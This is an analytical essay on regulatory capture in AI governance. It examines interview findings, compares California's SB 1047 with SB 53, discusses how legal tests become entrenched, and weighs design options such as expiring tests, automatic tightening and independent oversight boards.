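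In 17 interviews held in January and February 2024, congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups discussed regulatory capture in AI. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large firms might want the law to codify what they already do, which would spare them further spending and force competitors to match them.

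In 15 of the 17 interviews, people named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, meaning that companies steer which problems policymakers discuss and which standards they treat as normal. People named direct lobbying in 13 interviews, influence over academics (who often depend on companies for money and computing power) in 10, and control of information that only the companies hold in 9. These counts don't measure how much each channel changed any law. The interviewer also showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, though the interviews took place before any of the three state laws existed.

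Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety techniques can themselves be a means of influence. Adapting an idea from Tim Wu, a legal scholar who studied how file-sharing programs got around copyright, they argue that some techniques help a company avoid an existing or proposed rule. In 2021, for example, Google told the European Commission that privacy methods that keep data out of a company's hands would make it hard to give regulators the dataset access that the draft AI Act required.

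Other techniques influence which rules get written. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called the science of testing AI models for danger "nascent", and Anthropic cited this in its 2024 letter on SB 1047 as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies' voluntary policies rely on such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yew and Judge think this combination directs governments towards funding research and trusting company promises. They compare the testers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

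The companies can fairly respond that they can replace a bad test within weeks, while a legislature may need a year or more. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. Company documents also cannot show whether a company called the science immature out of caution or convenience.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California offers the best case for testing these suspicions because the same senator wrote a strict bill that failed and a milder one that passed. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

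| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations and 100 million dollars in training cost | Above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above 500 million dollars in company revenue |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None; the preamble says safety depends partly on "due care" |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes a report |
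| Safety plan | Specific enough for an outsider to check compliance | A description of the developer's approach to ten subjects, which it must then follow |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down promptly | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026, with a redacted report made public | None; the developer says how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
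| Cloud providers | Must identify customers able to train covered models, and be able to cut them off | No duty |
| Money at risk | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to 1 million dollars per violation |
| Updating | Agency revises thresholds and audit rules yearly, with a board's approval | Department recommends new definitions to the Legislature yearly |

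Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 stops injured people from suing under ordinary law. SB 53 left out SB 1047's statutory duty of care, the Attorney General's right to recover damages, and penalties that grew with the size of the model. On a model that cost $140 million to train, SB 1047's penalties would have reached $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one, but only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a developer that simply fails to publish its framework, SB 53's fine is probably the clearer threat. SB 53 also added a duty to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

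### Capture or the price of passage

The case for capture starts with the fact that SB 53 dropped the audits, liability and prescriptive duties that developers and trade groups had objected to in SB 1047. It kept the same computing threshold, although Newsom's veto message had complained that looking only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports for the San Francisco Public Press that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The Legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already publish safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", and the act accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. This is close to what the former congressional staffer described.

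The other reading is that SB 53's supporters gave up only what they had to. A stricter bill had already passed both houses without becoming law, so the alternative to SB 53 was probably no law. The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). Much of its content came from a report by an expert group, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Several business groups still opposed the bill or wanted it changed. Supporters called it a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and within ten months Illinois went further by requiring audits.

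The second reading better explains why SB 53 passed, but it does not absolve the industry. Companies had lobbied for the veto, so they were partly responsible for the concessions the sponsors later made. Whether the result harmed the public depends on whether Newsom would have signed a stronger bill in 2025, which nobody can know. An early draft of SB 53 included an audit requirement, which suggests its sponsors thought there was some chance he would.

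If the law was a first step, California should be able to tighten it. The changes OpenAI requested in August 2026 would do that, and the state now has a voluntary verification scheme. But three other California bills have lost an audit requirement in the Legislature, as one would expect from B's incentives in the example.

### Rules that preserve old tests

A strict rule can also go wrong by staying in place too long. If a law names a particular test, the people who have invested in that test have reason to keep it after it stops working. Suppose a certifier has built its staff and software around one method, and switching to a better one would cost it 4 million dollars and let new rivals start on equal terms. The certifier would then have reason to oppose the change. A developer whose models pass the old test would also rather keep it, and legislators may mistake the agreement between certifier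 and developer for expert opinion.

European car regulation shows this risk. Until 2017 the EU measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a laboratory test last updated in the 1990s. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42 percent more by 2015. Manufacturers had learned to design for the test. When the EU replaced the test, carmakers insisted that the switch not make their targets harder to meet.

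AI tests go out of date quickly. Dickinson, who opposes most laws written for a particular technology, says American agencies often avoid revising rules because doing so involves so many procedures and lawsuits. He would leave AI mainly to general law, such as contract, fraud and tort, which courts adapt case by case. General law has no tests to become outdated, but it is poorly suited to catastrophic risks because courts would have to build up precedent from a series of catastrophes.

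SB 53 avoids the problem by leaving the choice of test to developers. This keeps the law current if they are conscientious, but it also allows a developer with an undemanding framework to keep it.

### Binding later majorities

Even if a rule is sound and up to date, designing it to last makes it harder for later voters to reverse, and it is fair to ask what gives its designers the right to do that. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment broadly as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. Courts and scholars object when politicians do this formally, for instance by passing a law that claims to be unrepealable or drawing election districts to suit themselves. They mostly ignore attempts to get the same result by changing who has power and what those people want.

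Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants to protect climate rules from its successors. Courts would reject an unrepealable statute, but few lawyers would object if the coalition created a market in emission permits, whose traders would then lobby to keep the rules. Their real examples include Social Security, which Franklin Roosevelt designed so that no politician could scrap it, and a 2011 Wisconsin law that weakened most public-sector unions but exempted all those that had endorsed the Republican governor. They find no fully convincing reason to condemn formal methods like the statute and excuse informal ones like the permit market, and they end up doubting that entrenchment has clear boundaries.

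If they are right, building a constituency for an AI rule differs from ordinary politics only in degree. Farm subsidies create farmers who defend subsidies, and few people call that a constitutional problem. But the degree matters. A later majority can repeal an ordinary safety statute with an ordinary vote, even if many auditors testify against it. The Wisconsin law was worse than Social Security because it disabled its opponents instead of winning supporters. An AI rule that raised its defenders' incomes would be easier to justify than one that stopped its critics from organising.

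Supporters of AI rules also argue that some harms are irreversible. Lawmakers can pass a missing law next year, but they cannot undo a pandemic that a model helped to start. But almost every coalition believes its own policy prevents something irreversible, including opponents of regulation who think it will make America lose the race with China. Lawmakers also know unusually little about which AI rules work, which is a reason not to make today's choices hard to revise. The argument from irreversible harm is stronger for protecting oversight itself, including inspectors and reporting channels, than for protecting any particular standard.

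A drafter can also ask whether she would defend each term in public on its merits. She could easily defend a pooled levy that keeps auditors independent, but not a tax credit whose only purpose is to make repeal painful, and opponents will eventually point this out.

### Designs that might help

One way to stop firms from defending empty rules is to reward them for results instead of paperwork. A developer would get its tax credit or legal protection only if outsiders found that its safeguards worked. But the most important result is whether a disaster happens, and disasters are too rare to show whether a rule works. Suppose five developers each run a 1.5 percent chance of a disaster every year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.985^50, or about 47 percent. If a rule halved the danger, that chance would rise to 0.9925^50, or about 69 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore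 be weak evidence that the rule worked.

The payment would have to depend on something more frequent, such as how often hired attackers get past a model's safeguards. Developers would then train their models against the attacks they expected. Testers can keep their methods secret and change them often, but this makes it harder for a developer to challenge a bad result, and someone still has to decide which attacks resemble the real danger. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that companies already influence which measures are chosen.

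A legislature could also schedule the rule to tighten automatically. For example, the share of attacks that safeguards must withstand might rise from 90 to 95 percent after two years unless the agency votes otherwise. Opponents would then have to win a vote instead of just waiting. Even SB 1047 did not go this far, since its old thresholds would have stayed in force if the agency missed its first deadline. California's electric-car quota did rise automatically, but the scheduled increases gave carmakers a reason to ask Congress to cancel it before a known date. Automatic tightening also requires drafters to pick numbers years in advance, with less information than they would have later.

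It may be better to keep the rule and let only the test expire. After two years, an old test would no longer count, and developers would have to pass a newly approved one. If a hostile administration approved none, the law would need a fallback, such as the latest test used by another government's AI safety institute. The fallback would keep the rule current, but it would hand part of the decision to officials whom local voters cannot remove, which brings back the problem of legitimacy.

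Drafters could give stakes in a rule to parties that want different things. Developers want cheap compliance, auditors want frequent audits, and an insurer that covers disasters wants the audits to catch problems. If all of them have to accept a change, none can easily bend the rule to suit itself, but they can still bargain. Auditors might accept an easier standard in exchange for twice as many audits, and developers might agree to pay for them, leaving only the insurer to object. A rule with many defenders is also harder to update, because each may lose from a new procedure.

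Publishing what the state learns would let outsiders notice a bargain of this kind. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California to produce a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but the data will be anonymised and combined, so readers will not be able to tell which developer's safeguards failed. If officials keep to their view that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, the first summary will leave out the best-known AI incident of the year and make the law look more successful than it was. Publishing each developer's results would be more useful but would also give developers more reason to hide them. Publication also helps only if somebody reads the reports, and most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency requirements are enough to curb industry influence.

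The last proposal is to give power over the rule to people who gain nothing from it. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, to approve the state's thresholds and audit rules. Nobody with a financial interest in a company it supervised could have served. One seat was for the AI industry, and someone from a smaller company could have filled it. But the governor or legislative leaders who appointed members could have dismissed them at will. Suitable people may also be scarce. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought few credible experts both had no ties to industry and would refuse a job there later.

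Board members with no financial stake in a scheme have no financial reason to defend their board. SB 1047's board died with the bill, and SB 813 lost its commission in August 2026 but kept its private verifiers. A legislature might therefore let firms earn money from the scheme while a board with no stake in it decides how strict the rules are. Auditors and insurers would then defend the scheme without having a vote on its tests. Companies that wanted weaker tests would try to influence appointments to the board, which is easier than repealing a law and attracts much less attention.
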